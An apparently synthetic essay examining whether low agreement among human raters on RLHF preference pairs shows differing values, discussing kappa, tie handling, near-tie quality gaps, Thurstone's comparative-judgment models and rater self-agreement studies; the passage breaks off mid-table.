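# Why low agreement on preference pairs does not by itself show value pluralism

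## Preference pairs, agreement rates and the argument from low agreement

A preference pair is two responses to the same prompt, shown to a rater who says which is better. Much of the literature calls raters annotators or labelers. Developers of AI language models collect these choices in large numbers. They use them to train models to give responses like the ones raters picked, and to compare finished models by counting how often raters prefer each model's answers.

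On several well-known datasets, two raters who judge the same pair of responses choose the same one about three-quarters of the time, compared with half the time if they chose at random. Some researchers infer that the raters hold different values, and that a model trained on their pooled choices represents nobody in particular. Others attribute the disagreement to careless or uncertain labelling.

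### From choices to a reward model

The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Coyne's *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) breaks it into four steps. Raters compare a model's outputs by some criterion, such as harmfulness. If several raters judged the same output, the developers combine their answers, for instance by majority vote. They then fit a reward model, a second model that gives any response a numerical score, and finally adjust the language model to produce higher-scoring responses. Newer methods such as direct preference optimization skip the separate reward model but learn from the same pairs.

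The link between scores and choices is normally the Bradley–Terry formula, which Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, state in this form, with r for the score of a response:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

If A and B have equal scores, the probability that a rater picks A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A is ahead by one point and 95% if A is ahead by three. The formula has no term for who is choosing, so all raters share one scale in this model. But because the formula gives a probability for each choice, raters who share a scale can still disagree, especially on pairs with close scores.

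### Measuring agreement

The agreement rate is the share of pairs on which two different raters choose the same response. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) defines it as the probability that two randomly selected judges agree on a randomly selected question. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early study that trained a model on comparisons of summaries, labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time in the training data. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, reports 72.6% for the labelers who produced the training data and 77.3% for a separate group who produced none. OpenAI had screened only the training labelers with a test, yet they agreed less often than the other group. This is a small reason not to treat the rate as a measure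 of how like-minded a group is.

Some agreement is luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for it by comparing the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement that two raters would reach by chance given how often each uses each answer, p_e:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two raters judge 100 pairs and agree on 73. If each picks the left-hand response half the time, chance would produce agreement on 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 50% of pairs, and kappa is (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.46. If each instead picks the left-hand response 80% of the time, chance agreement rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%, and the same 73% gives a kappa of (0.73 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.16.

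The effect appears in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), for which Smart, Ahmed and colleagues classified 94 research papers and reported their agreement on each question. They agreed 88.8% of the time on whether a paper treats values as measurable, with a kappa of 0.54, and 86.8% of the time on whose values a paper refers to, with a kappa of 0.30. They also report an adjusted kappa, equal to twice the agreement rate minus one, for cases where one answer is much more common than the other. For preference pairs in random left-right order, the two kappas are nearly equal, and an agreement rate of 73% gives about 0.46 on either.

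Kappa corrects for chance agreement but doesn't show why raters disagree. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had crowd workers and experts compare answers, some of which they had deliberately shortened or given factual errors or bad grammar. Kappa between the crowd and the experts was 0.08, barely above chance. On the Elo scale, a rating system borrowed from chess, the crowd rated answers with several major factual errors at 1025 and correct ones at 1091, while the experts rated them at 892 and 1162. Wu and Aji attribute the difference to crowd workers not checking the facts. If they are right, much of the disagreement reflects differences in diligence, so the low kappa is poor evidence of a clash of values.

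### What happens to ties

The same judgements can also yield different agreement rates, depending on how researchers count ties. MT-Bench is a set of 80 test questions for chatbots. Zheng and colleagues had 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare six models' answers to these questions, with the option of calling a tie. On the first turn, raters gave the same verdict 63% of the time with ties included and 81% with ties dropped. On the second turn, the figures were 67% and 82%. The paper's headline figure of over 80% agreement between humans excludes ties.

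Part of this difference arises because random judges match one time in three when there are three possible verdicts and one time in two when there are two. After correcting for chance at those levels, as kappa does, agreement is still lower with ties (0.45) than without (0.62). The published vote counts, 721 with ties and 479 without, imply that raters preferred opposite responses in only about 13% of comparisons. In about 24%, one rater called a tie while the other had a preference.

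The contrast is sharper in *Distill, Debate, Discover* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI systems that write research proposals. Two researchers in natural language processing ranked four proposals on each of ten topics, by five criteria, with ties allowed. They agreed exactly on 44.0% of the 150 head-to-head comparisons derived from these rankings, but their "non-contradiction" rate, which counts everything except opposite preferences, was 90.0%. On the clarity criterion, exact agreement was 20% and non-contradiction was 100%, meaning that they never favored opposite proposals in 30 comparisons. One of them called many more ties than the other, up to 83% of the comparisons on a single criterion. The sample is small (the 95% interval for exact agreement runs from 30% to 58%), but the gap between 44% and 90% is large enough not to depend on a precise estimate.

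*Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) reports a similar split. It compared a trained in-house group with outside raters on 209 pairs, and the two groups gave the same verdict on 70% of them and opposite verdicts on 4.5%.

| Study | Same verdict | One tie, one preference | Opposite preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, first turn | 63% | about 24% | about 13% |
| Ma and colleagues | 44% | 46% | 10% |
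| *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* | 70% | 25.5% | 4.5% |

A rater who calls a tie and a rater who slightly prefers response A may have the same values and differ only in how large a gap in quality must be before they report it. If the interface has no tie button, raters who find the responses about equally good must still pick one, and their picks can lower the agreement rate even among people with identical values.

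### Two senses of value pluralism

In moral philosophy, value pluralism is a thesis about value itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) describes it as the view that there are several different moral values, which reduce neither to each other nor to one "supervalue". Monists hold that there is only one ultimate value. Hedonist utilitarians, for example, think friendship and knowledge matter only because of the pleasure they bring. W. D. Ross was a pluralist because he believed in several basic duties with nothing in common. *The Specification Trap* (2025) applies this sense of pluralism to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want, and calls pluralism a claim about "the structure of the value domain".

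Most alignment writing uses "value pluralism" to mean that people's values differ. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) describes the challenge as navigating the partly overlapping and sometimes conflicting values of the different parties an AI system serves. That people's values differ is a claim about a population, which surveys or experiments could in principle settle.

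Pluralism in the philosopher's sense and differences in people's values are separate matters, and neither entails the other. If everybody in a town believed that liberty, friendship and knowledge are separate goods with no common measure, and struck the same balance between them, pluralism might well be true, yet the residents' values would not differ. If one neighbor thinks that only pleasure matters and another that only knowledge does, their values differ sharply. Monism may still be true, with at least one of them mistaken about which value is ultimate. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes a related point about politics, that a defense of tolerance for different value systems need not assume that there are plural moral values.

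Philosophers who defend pluralism also often start from a different kind of evidence, the experience of a single person. Michael Stocker and Bernard Williams, for example, argued that someone who has made the right choice can still reasonably regret the rejected option, which would be strange if the choice had been between more and less of one thing. How often two strangers agree about a chatbot's answers has no obvious bearing on that argument. Pluralism could even be another reason why people with the same values choose differently. Some pluralists think that certain values cannot be ranked against each other, so two people choosing between them might choose differently while agreeing on everything at stake.

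Writers on AI do not always distinguish these senses. Smart and colleagues found that 79% of the 94 papers in their review neither defined nor described values, and that 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values. They themselves begin with the philosophical definition of pluralism but then say that pluralism recognizes values as culturally relative and variable across societies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, however, moral pluralism does not entail relativism. The distinction also seems to have been hard to apply. When Smart and colleagues classified the papers as monist or pluralist, they agreed on 54%, with a kappa of 0.22.

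### The argument from low agreement

The argument concerns pluralism in the alignment sense. Written out, it runs as follows:

1. Raters often choose differently on the same preference pair.
2. Raters with the same values would choose alike.
3. So the raters' values differ.
4. So no single set of preferences represents them all.

A similar argument appears in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a widely read survey. Under the heading that a single reward function cannot represent a diverse society, the survey cites agreement rates of 63% to 77% and concludes that condensing varied feedback into one reward model, without taking the differences into account, is "a fundamentally misspecified problem". It also cites a study that found distinct clusters of human feedback, which is better evidence than the agreement rates, and it lists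 expertise and capabilities beside preferences among the ways people vary. That broader list supports the practical complaint about reward models, but it gives less support to the conclusion that values differ, because people can differ in expertise and still share the same values.

Premise 1 is well documented, though the measured rate of disagreement depends on how ties are treated. The last step is also fairly safe, because no single ranking can match two people whose values really rank a pair in opposite ways. The dispute is over premise 2, that raters with the same values would choose alike.

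A value difference is a difference in what people think matters, or how much. Premise 2 holds only if nothing except values affects a choice between two responses. But one rater may believe a statement that another knows is false. One may take the instructions to be about accuracy while another takes them to be about tone. Raters also differ in skill and get tired, and a rater shown the same pair a week later may choose the other response.

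A defender could use a weaker premise, that raters with the same values would agree more often than the raters in the data do. This is much more plausible, but unlike the original premise, it requires an estimate of how often people with the same values would agree on these pairs under these instructions. If they would agree 95% of the time, an observed rate of 73% leaves a large gap to explain, but if they would agree only 73% of the time, there is no gap for differences in values to explain.

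### Disagreement as value and disagreement as error

Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) make the fullest case for treating disagreement as a reflection of values, in *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*. They use "human label variation" to mean legitimate differences between annotators, as opposed to mistakes. By their account, the field of natural language processing first treated this variation as noise to discard and later as a signal that could improve models. They argue that preserving it should be a *Selbstzweck*, German for an end in itself, because it embodies the plurality of human values. In preference data, they write, annotators may weigh accuracy, brevity, empathy and tone differently without being in error. They want developers to recruit raters as carefully as survey researchers recruit respondents, to publish each rater's choices instead of one merged label, and to collect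 richer feedback than a choice between two responses.

These proposals are sensible, and most would be worth adopting whatever the cause of disagreement, but the paper is weaker as evidence about values. Xu and colleagues count "genuine task ambiguity" as label variation alongside human subjectivity, and ambiguity is not a matter of values. One of their examples asks whether a sentence about technological advances coming in waves implies that advances in electronics also come in waves. Of the annotators, 82 said that it does, 17 were neutral and one saw a contradiction. Xu and colleagues attribute the split to how people understood the relation between the terms. In another example, two annotators choose differently between two responses offering recipes for blue cocktails, one that goes straight to the recipes and one that opens with a friendly introduction. They may have lasting differences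 in taste, or either might choose differently on another day.

Xu and colleagues cite *Diverging Preferences* (2024) for the estimate that pure annotation error explains fewer than a quarter of disagreements in two preference datasets, but they acknowledge in an appendix that reliably separating error from legitimate variation remains hard, even when annotators explain their choices. Other papers with similar sympathies are also careful. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) says that disagreement can reflect ambiguity and subjective interpretation as well as value pluralism. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels, concedes that three annotators per post are too few to tell real differences from noise, since a two-to-one split could mean that one of them misread the post.

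Papers on training methods tend to treat disagreement as error. Zhu and colleagues name annotator disagreement, along with ambiguous pairs and labelling errors, as a source of noise in the training signal. They assume a "ground-truth" reward and consider two cases, one in which every label has the same chance of being reversed and one in which reversal is more likely when the true scores are closer. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) lists disagreement and subjective judgement among the causes of annotation error. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates error rates for two public datasets, 38.97% for HH-RLHF and 47.77% for SHP. With two options, a label that is wrong half the time carries no information, so the SHP estimate implies that people's choices in that dataset are close to worthless as a guide to the truth. Many SHP pairs may instead have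 no single right answer, but a method that assumes a ground-truth reward cannot test for that.

Some evidence supports averaging. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, taking the most common label from three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, as we would expect if individual labels contained random mistakes that cancel out. But agreement would also rise if a minority of labelers had settled, different values and the researchers happened to side with the majority, because the minority would lose most of the votes. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) identifies the assumption behind averaging, that aggregation recovers a true signal when annotators disagree, and a more basic one, that each person has a preference about the responses to begin with.

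Whether disagreement counts as error depends partly on what the raters are asked to do. Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters, who may extend the designers' own judgements to new cases, supply evidence about some matter, or exercise authority as representatives of the public. Agreement statistics are a reasonable check on quality when raters are applying the designers' standard, because disagreement can then be treated as statistical noise. Coyne considers those statistics "clearly out of place" when the raters' job is to show what a population prefers, since there was never a reason to expect agreement. A choice can therefore be both an error and an expression of values, as when a rater fails to apply the designers' standard because the guidelines offend her.

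Each reading makes a claim about why raters differ, which the agreement rate doesn't measure. A rate of 73%, for example, could arise in at least two ways. All the raters might have the same values and each pick the better response 84% of the time, with independent errors. Two raters would then agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 0.84 × 0.84 + 0.16 × 0.16, or 73%, of pairs. Alternatively, the raters might make no errors but belong to two equally large camps with different values, which make opposite choices on 54% of the pairs. Two raters drawn at random come from different camps half the time, so they would disagree on 27% of pairs and agree on 73%. Showing everyone the same pairs again would distinguish these cases, since only the raters in the first case would contradict themselves. But it would not show that the camps differ in values. If they differed instead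 in how they understood the instructions, or in what they believed about the facts, the raters would still repeat their choices and the agreement rate would still be 73%.

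## Close comparisons and the size of the quality gap

Careful raters with the same values can disagree on a quarter of pairs. When two responses are almost equally good, a rater's choice can depend on which sentence caught her eye or how closely she read the last paragraph, and these vary between raters. The quality gap is how much better one response is than the other by a standard the raters share. Noise is variation in a rater's choices that does not recur when she judges the same pair again. A near-tie is a pair whose quality gap is small compared with the noise.

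### Agreement at different gaps

The Bradley–Terry formula, in which all raters share one scale, makes it possible to work out how much disagreement near-ties produce. If the better response is ahead by d points, a rater picks it with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

Statisticians call these points logits. A gap of one logit means odds of about 2.7 to 1 that a rater picks the better response, and two logits mean odds of about 7.4 to 1. For two raters who judge independently,

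agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

| Quality gap (logits) | Each rater picks the better response | Two raters agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 53% |
| 1 | 73% | 61% |
| 2 | 88% | 79% |
| 3 | 95% | 91% |

Agreement rises slowly at first as the quality gap widens. With a gap of half a logit, each rater has a 62% chance of preferring the better response, but two raters agree only slightly more often than they would by chance.

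*Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports 72% agreement among its labelers. Raters with identical values would agree that often if each picked the better response 83% of the time, which corresponds to a quality gap of 1.6 logits on every pair.

Real datasets mix close pairs with easy ones. If half the pairs had a gap of 0.5 logits and the other half a gap of 3, two raters would again agree on 72%. If three-quarters of the pairs were close, the rate would fall to 62%, even with the same raters holding the same values. Agreement rates in different datasets therefore depend partly on how close the pairs are, and a developer who starts comparing outputs from a single model should expect the rate to drop.

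The calculation assumes that raters make their mistakes independently. If they share a bias, such as a liking for long answers, they will often make the same mistake and so agree more than the calculation predicts.

The formula also measures the gap relative to the noise. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, make this explicit by adding a term q for how noisy judgements are on a given prompt:

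P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B) / q))

Doubling both q and the difference between the scores leaves every probability unchanged, so we can estimate only their ratio from choices alone. A gap of 1.6 logits might be a small difference that raters judge carefully, a large one that they judge carelessly, or a large one on a prompt so vague that raters can't tell what a good answer would be.

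### Easy and hard pairs

If near-ties cause much of the disagreement, raters should agree more often on pairs with wide quality gaps. Testing this requires sorting pairs by gap, preferably without using the answers of the raters whose agreement is being measured.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports how often the OpenAI researchers who ran the study agreed with each other when they judged summaries themselves. They agreed about 65% of the time on their hardest comparisons, which were between two summaries from the same model, and about 80% of the time on their easiest, which were between a summary written by a person and one from a model trained without human feedback. Under the formula, these rates correspond to gaps of about 1.2 and 2.1 logits, so a difference of less than one logit would account for the change.

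The researchers' results also help estimate how often people with the same values would agree, which the weaker version of the argument from low agreement requires. These researchers come closer to sharing a standard than most groups of raters. They had compared many summaries, discussed their disagreements and written instructions that placed faithfulness to the original post above brevity and style. On one set of comparisons they still agreed with each other only 73% of the time, give or take 4 points, about the same as the 72% among the labelers they hired. They may not have shared every priority, since they wrote in their instructions that there are no "hard and fast rules" for trading one quality against another. But it would be odd to take the labelers' rate as a sign of clashing values when the people who wrote the standard did no better.

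When the researchers discussed comparisons with each other, agreement rose to about 95%. Discussion can expose a misreading or clarify the task, and disagreements resolved this easily probably did not come from deeply held values. But people also give way to colleagues to be agreeable, especially when little is at stake, so we can't tell from the 95% rate how much of the increase came from corrected mistakes and how much from polite concessions.

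Comparisons between human and automated judgments also provide evidence that agreement rises with the quality gap. In the benchmark *ReFigBench* (2026), AI systems rebuild scientific figures as editable PowerPoint slides. An automated judge scores the results, and people separately say which of two they prefer. Across 2,990 clear human preferences, people agreed with the judge about half the time when its scores differed by less than two points, and 87.0% of the time when the scores differed by more than ten. Agreement was also lower on pairs that compared two workflows within the same configuration (65.1%) than on pairs from different configurations (75.3%).

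The judge's scores do not depend on the human choices, which is an advantage. At wide margins, they also help estimate how often people agree with each other. If raters agree with the judge on 87% of these pairs and choose independently, any two of them should agree on at least 77% (0.87² + 0.13²). The scores reveal almost nothing about human agreement at narrow margins, because raters who agree with the judge half the time might all agree with one another if the judge is wrong about half the pairs. The benchmark's 59.1% agreement rate for two humans is a single figure pooled over 154 pairs.

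The MT-Bench results have the same limitation. Agreement rises from 70% to nearly 100% as the difference between two models' win rates grows, but this is agreement between GPT-4 and human raters, excluding ties. A win rate is also an average, so a model that usually wins can still give a poor answer to the question a rater sees.

### Asking raters how strongly they prefer a response

Researchers can also ask raters how large the quality gap seemed. In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) had raters choose between two responses and then say whether their choice was significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (an option that also covered being unsure). They trained one reward model for safety and another for helpfulness, and checked how often each model gave the higher score to the response the rater had picked.

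| Rater's stated preference | Safety model on safety pairs | Helpfulness model on helpfulness pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 94.3% | 80.7% |
| Better | 76.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 65.7% | 60.9% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 55.3% | 54.7% |

On pairs that raters found close, the models did little better than guessing, as we would expect if the raters' choices were mostly noise. But the training may have made accuracy rise more steeply with the strength of the stated preference, because Touvron and his coauthors required a larger difference in scores for pairs with a strong preference. They say that human raters also agree more often on distinct responses, but they give no figures.

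A 2026 audit of HelpSteer3, a dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, compares human raters with one another. HelpSteer3 raters mark their preference from 1 (slight) to 3 (strong) in favor of either response, with no option for a tie. Khorasani and colleagues held out one rater's vote on a pair and, if the remaining raters all favored the same response, checked whether the held-out rater had chosen it too. They also averaged the strength of the remaining votes. The held-out rater agreed in 96.35% of the 3,236 cases where the average strength was between 1 and 1.5, and in all 3,929 cases where it was higher.

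The perfect scores follow from the way NVIDIA built the dataset, so they give less support to the near-tie explanation than they appear to. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) explain in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that three to five raters judged each pair. The team kept the three votes closest to one another and discarded the pair if those three spanned more than two points. Because the scale has no zero, a slight preference for A (−1) and a slight preference for B (+1) are already two points apart. A slight preference for A and a moderate preference for B (+2) are three points apart, which exceeds the limit.

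So an opposing vote could stay in the dataset only if all three votes were slight. If the other two raters average more than 1.5, at least one of them gave a 2 or a 3, and NVIDIA would have discarded the pair if the held-out rater had disagreed. The dataset therefore can't contain a held-out rater who contradicts them, whatever the raters thought.

The published counts fit this explanation exactly. A rate of 96.35% on 3,236 votes means 118 disagreements. The audit counts a held-out vote only when the other two raters agree, so a pair that splits two to one supplies one vote, the dissenter's, while a unanimous pair supplies three. With 118 split pairs and 2,349 unanimous ones, the total is 118 + 3 × 2,349 = 7,165 votes, the number in the audit.

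The same filter makes it hard to learn from these datasets how often raters hold strong, opposite preferences. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) describes a pair with votes of −3, −1, 2 and 3. The closest three votes, −1, 2 and 3, span four points, so the team dropped the pair. The filter removed 10% of all tasks. After filtering, weighted Cohen's kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more heavily, was 0.843. *Diverging Preferences*, which analyzed three to five raters' judgements per pair in HelpSteer2, reports 0.389 on the same statistic.

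Wang and colleagues removed such pairs because they suspected that the task was too subjective or that raters had missed something important. This is reasonable for building training data, but it discards the disagreements that someone looking for differences in values would most want to examine.

*Diverging Preferences* takes the opposite approach and collects pairs on which raters favored different responses, leaving out those where every vote was a tie or a slight preference. These pairs are evidence against explaining all disagreement by near-ties, because at least one rater thought the gap was more than slight. But a pair qualifies if one rater clearly prefers A and another slightly prefers B, and ordinary noise could produce that combination from a moderate gap. Even strong, opposite preferences could arise if one rater overlooked a serious error.

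### Hesitation while reading

A rater who finds a choice close should hesitate, and that hesitation can be measured regardless of which response she picks. To record it, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, blurred the text so that people had to move the mouse over the words to read them. Three hundred participants judged 1,000 pairs from the helpfulness portion of HH-RLHF, with three participants per pair. Agreement was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25 (on the same scale as kappa).

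About 18% of participants went back and forth between the two responses. This was more common among participants who disagreed with each other than among those who agreed (p = 0.002). Those who disagreed also read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315. If most disagreement came from people with firm, opposite values, they would have no obvious reason to hesitate more than people who agreed.

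The differences are small, though, and the evidence is mixed. Participants who agreed were more likely to have re-read some part of the text, so re-reading may sometimes be a sign of care. De Langis and colleagues also found no relation between how similar two responses were in meaning and how often people re-read them. That isn't strong evidence against the near-tie explanation, since two very different recipes can be equally good. A bigger problem is that people would also go back and forth if they were torn between two things they value, such as frankness and kindness, or if they thought the responses couldn't be ranked at all.

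### When the raters' own answers define the gap

Much of the evidence on quality gaps uses the raters' own choices to decide which pairs were close. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) had panels of eight to ten raters compare responses to about 100 prompts, both as text and as audio. It sorted the prompts by the panel's winning margin and tested how many raters were needed to match the panel's choice. With text, a single rater matched the panel 49% of the time when the margin was smallest and 78% when it was largest. With audio, the figures were 52% and 76%.

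This is useful for deciding how many raters to hire, and the paper suggests two instead of three when the margin is wide. But it nearly restates what a wide margin means. If 90% of raters prefer A, two chosen at random will agree 82% of the time, and if 50% prefer A, they will agree half the time. These figures come from the same formula, p² + (1 − p)², where p is now the share of votes, and they would hold whether the minority was confused, inattentive or committed to different values. Finding that agreement rises with a gap measured by vote share therefore doesn't show why raters disagree.

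*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) has a milder version of this problem. It studies AI systems that search the scientific literature and write long reports. Five experts ranked reports from six such systems on 200 questions, with two experts judging each set of three reports, which gave 600 head-to-head comparisons. The two experts agreed on 55.0% of these, counting it as a disagreement if only one of them called a tie. The researchers then recalculated the rate for smaller groups of systems to see how much it depends on which systems are compared.

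| Systems compared, by their rank in the experts' judgements | Agreement between experts |
|---|---|
| First and sixth | 73.1% |
| First, third and sixth | 64.1% |
| All six | 55.0% |
| First, second and third | 57.0% |
| First and second | 55.3% |

The near-tie explanation predicts this pattern, and the data compare humans with humans. But the ranks come from the same experts' answers. A system finishes first partly because two experts both preferred it, so choosing the top- and bottom-ranked systems favors pairs on which experts agreed. Even if the experts had ranked the reports at random, some system would have come first by luck, and agreement about it would have looked slightly better than chance.

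The circularity is only partial, because each system's rank also depends on its comparisons with the other four. If the systems appeared equally often, each pair was compared about 40 times, which is too few to rule out chance as the source of an 18-point difference.

Hwang and colleagues report that agreement between experts rises from 55.0% to 82.9% if they give half credit when one expert calls a tie and the other has a preference. Half credit could raise agreement to 77.5% at most, so they probably gave full credit. If so, the experts preferred opposite reports in only about 17% of comparisons.

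Researchers could reduce the circularity by ranking the systems with one group of experts and measuring agreement in another, so that the same lucky votes don't affect both results. The larger problem is that agreement can rise with the quality gap even when raters have different values, and using separate groups would not fix it.

### Why lasting differences give the same curve

Suppose each rater has a lasting leaning toward one response in a pair, perhaps because she cares more about brevity than most people do. Let g be the average gap in favour of response A across all raters. A rater's leaning is her deviation from g, and leanings are normally distributed with mean zero and variance s². Each judgement also contains normally distributed noise with mean zero and variance σ². A rater picks response A when g plus her leaning plus the noise is greater than zero.

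For a rater chosen at random, the leaning and the noise are two independent sources of variation, so their variances add. The probability that she picks A is

p = Φ(g / √(s² + σ²))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Two different raters have separate leanings and separate noise, so they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², as before. The variances s² and σ² enter the result only through their sum.

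If the sum is 1, two raters agree on 50% of pairs when the average gap is 0, on 57% when it is 0.5, on 73% when it is 1 and on 96% when it is 2. These figures hold if s² is 0, in which case the raters have identical standards and all the variation is noise. They also hold if σ² is 0, in which case there is no noise, every rater would make the same choice each time she saw the pair, and all the disagreement comes from lasting differences between people. Any split between the two gives the same curve. (With Bradley–Terry noise, which has a slightly different shape from the normal distribution, the match is approximate.)

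The near-tie explanation predicts that agreement rises with the quality gap, but we would equally expect this if people weighed accuracy, length and tone differently. A response that is much better overall wins under almost any set of weights. When the responses are close overall, people with different weights will often choose differently, though each person may be completely consistent. This considerably weakens the evidence from easy and hard pairs.

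The equivalence goes back to *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), in which the psychologist Louis Thurstone set out a forerunner of this model. He began with one person who compares the same two objects many times and does not always give the same answer. He then applied the same equation to a group of people who each compare the objects once, so variation within one person and variation across a group became the same quantity in the mathematics.

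He was confident about this step for judgements of weight and less so for handwriting or school essays. He thought it safe to assume a normal distribution as long as the group was not "split in some curious way with prejudices" about particular features of what it was judging.

In *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* (1928), Thurstone asked 239 undergraduates at the University of Chicago which of two nationalities or races they would rather associate with, for all 210 pairs from a list of 21. He deliberately kept the group of students as mixed as he found it, and many had parents or grandparents born abroad. He placed all 21 nationalities and races on a single scale and used it to predict what share of students would choose each side of each pair. His predictions were off by 3 percentage points on average. When he repeated 21 of the pairs on the same form, the shares changed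 by about 2 points.

The students almost certainly differed in their attitudes, yet a model with one shared scale fitted their choices very well. So a reward model with one scale can fit a set of human preferences even if the people behind them wanted different things. The largest errors in Thurstone's data, averaging 6 points, involved Jews. Jewish students made up 15% of the group, and Thurstone noted that prejudice against Jews was common among the rest. He suspected that attitudes in this case might have formed two clusters instead of one bell-shaped distribution.

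Two clusters of raters with opposite preferences can also look like a near-tie. If half strongly prefer A and half strongly prefer B, the average gap is zero and the vote splits evenly, just as it would if nobody could tell the responses apart. Anyone who sorts pairs by vote share will put this pair among the closest, where disagreement seems to need no further explanation.

Gaps measured in other ways are more informative because they could count against the near-tie explanation. If people often disagreed about pairs in which one response was correct and the other full of errors, near-ties could not explain the disagreement. The OpenAI researchers' 80% agreement on their easiest comparisons and the 87% agreement with the *ReFigBench* judge at wide margins suggest that people usually agree when the difference is large.

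The disagreement that remains on close pairs could be noise, lasting differences or both. Hwang and colleagues attribute the low agreement in their data partly to systems of similar quality, but they also argue that experts have different notions of a good report. As evidence, they compare each expert's overall preferences with that expert's ratings on specific criteria. One expert's preferences most closely matched their ratings for relevance and coverage, while another expert gave more weight to whether citations supported the claims.

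This goes further than an agreement rate because it estimates what each person's choices depend on. But it rests on at most 30 comparisons per expert, and each expert judged different questions, some of which they had written themselves, so the apparent weights could differ because of the questions or by chance. Sorting the pairs more finely by quality gap would still give only the sum of s² and σ², but showing the same experts the same reports again could separate the two.

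## Raters who contradict themselves

Self-agreement is the share of pairs on which a rater makes the same choice when she sees the pair again. Because her values are the same both times, it helps to estimate how often people with the same values would agree. The weaker argument from low agreement depends on that estimate. If a rater repeats only 73% of her choices a few days later, a 73% agreement rate with a colleague is no reason to think the colleague has different values.

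### Self-agreement as a ceiling

If two raters share a standard, each picks the better response 84% of the time, and their errors are independent, they agree on 73% of pairs. The same calculation applies to one rater judging the pairs twice, so each would also repeat her own choice on 73% of them. Lasting differences between the raters in values, knowledge or how they read the instructions can only lower their agreement below 73%.

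The ceiling applies to the raters' average self-agreement, so one rater can agree with another more often than with herself. Suppose a careful rater always picks the better response, while a careless colleague with the same values picks it 70% of the time. The careless rater repeats her own choice on only 58% of pairs (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), but she agrees with the careful rater on 70%. Their self-agreement rates average 79%, which is still 9 points higher than their agreement with each other. That gap comes entirely from a difference in care, so a gap of this kind is a sign that raters differ in some lasting way, but not necessarily in their values.

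Natural language processing researchers often treat agreement between annotators as a sign that their labels are reliable. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) argue that researchers should also measure self-agreement (or intra-annotator agreement) to find out how stable labels are. But in the most widely used preference datasets, the same person seldom judges the same output twice, as Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. Evidence on self-agreement therefore comes from a few small studies and from neighboring fields.

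### Ten people, three days later

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a study of whether people like it when a chatbot uses what it remembers about them. Participants compared two answers to a question from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to their personal details and one without. They could call either answer much better or slightly better, or say the two were about the same. Ten participants came back three days later and judged 75 of the pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices.

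| First answer | Same response preferred three days later |
|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (58.6%) |
| Much better | 34 of 46 (73.9%) |
| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) |

These participants repeated their own choices less often than strangers agree in several well-known datasets, but the figures are not directly comparable. All 75 first answers were preferences, while the second time participants could also answer "about the same", which counted as a failure to repeat the choice. Ties made up 18% of the judgements in the study's main data. If they were as common among the repeats, participants answering at random would have matched their first answers 41% of the time, and the actual participants would have chosen the same option in about 83% of the cases where they still had a preference.

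The near-tie explanation predicts that slight preferences will be less stable than strong ones, and in this sample they were. With so few comparisons, though, the 95% interval for the 15-point difference runs from about −7 to +37 points, and it would be wider if it accounted for the data coming from only ten people. More strikingly, participants failed to repeat 12 of their 46 strong preferences, even though an AI evaluator had already selected pairs in which the two answers differed substantially.

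Because each participant judged answers to their own questions, the study has no agreement rate between raters to compare with the 68%. It can't show how much of the disagreement in other datasets is noise. But given its results, it is risky to assume that a rater who calls one response much better would say so again.

### The same annotators in two formats

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, measured both kinds of agreement on the same material. They had 33 annotators from a graduate computer science course judge 720 pairs of responses from a dataset published by Anthropic. In one format, annotators rated each response separately from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both responses together and chose one or said they had no preference. The researchers converted the ratings into choices by counting the higher-rated response as the chosen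 one and equal ratings as no preference. Each pair was judged by two annotators, who each used both formats, at different times and with the items in a new order.

| Comparison | Same verdict | Opposite preferences | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
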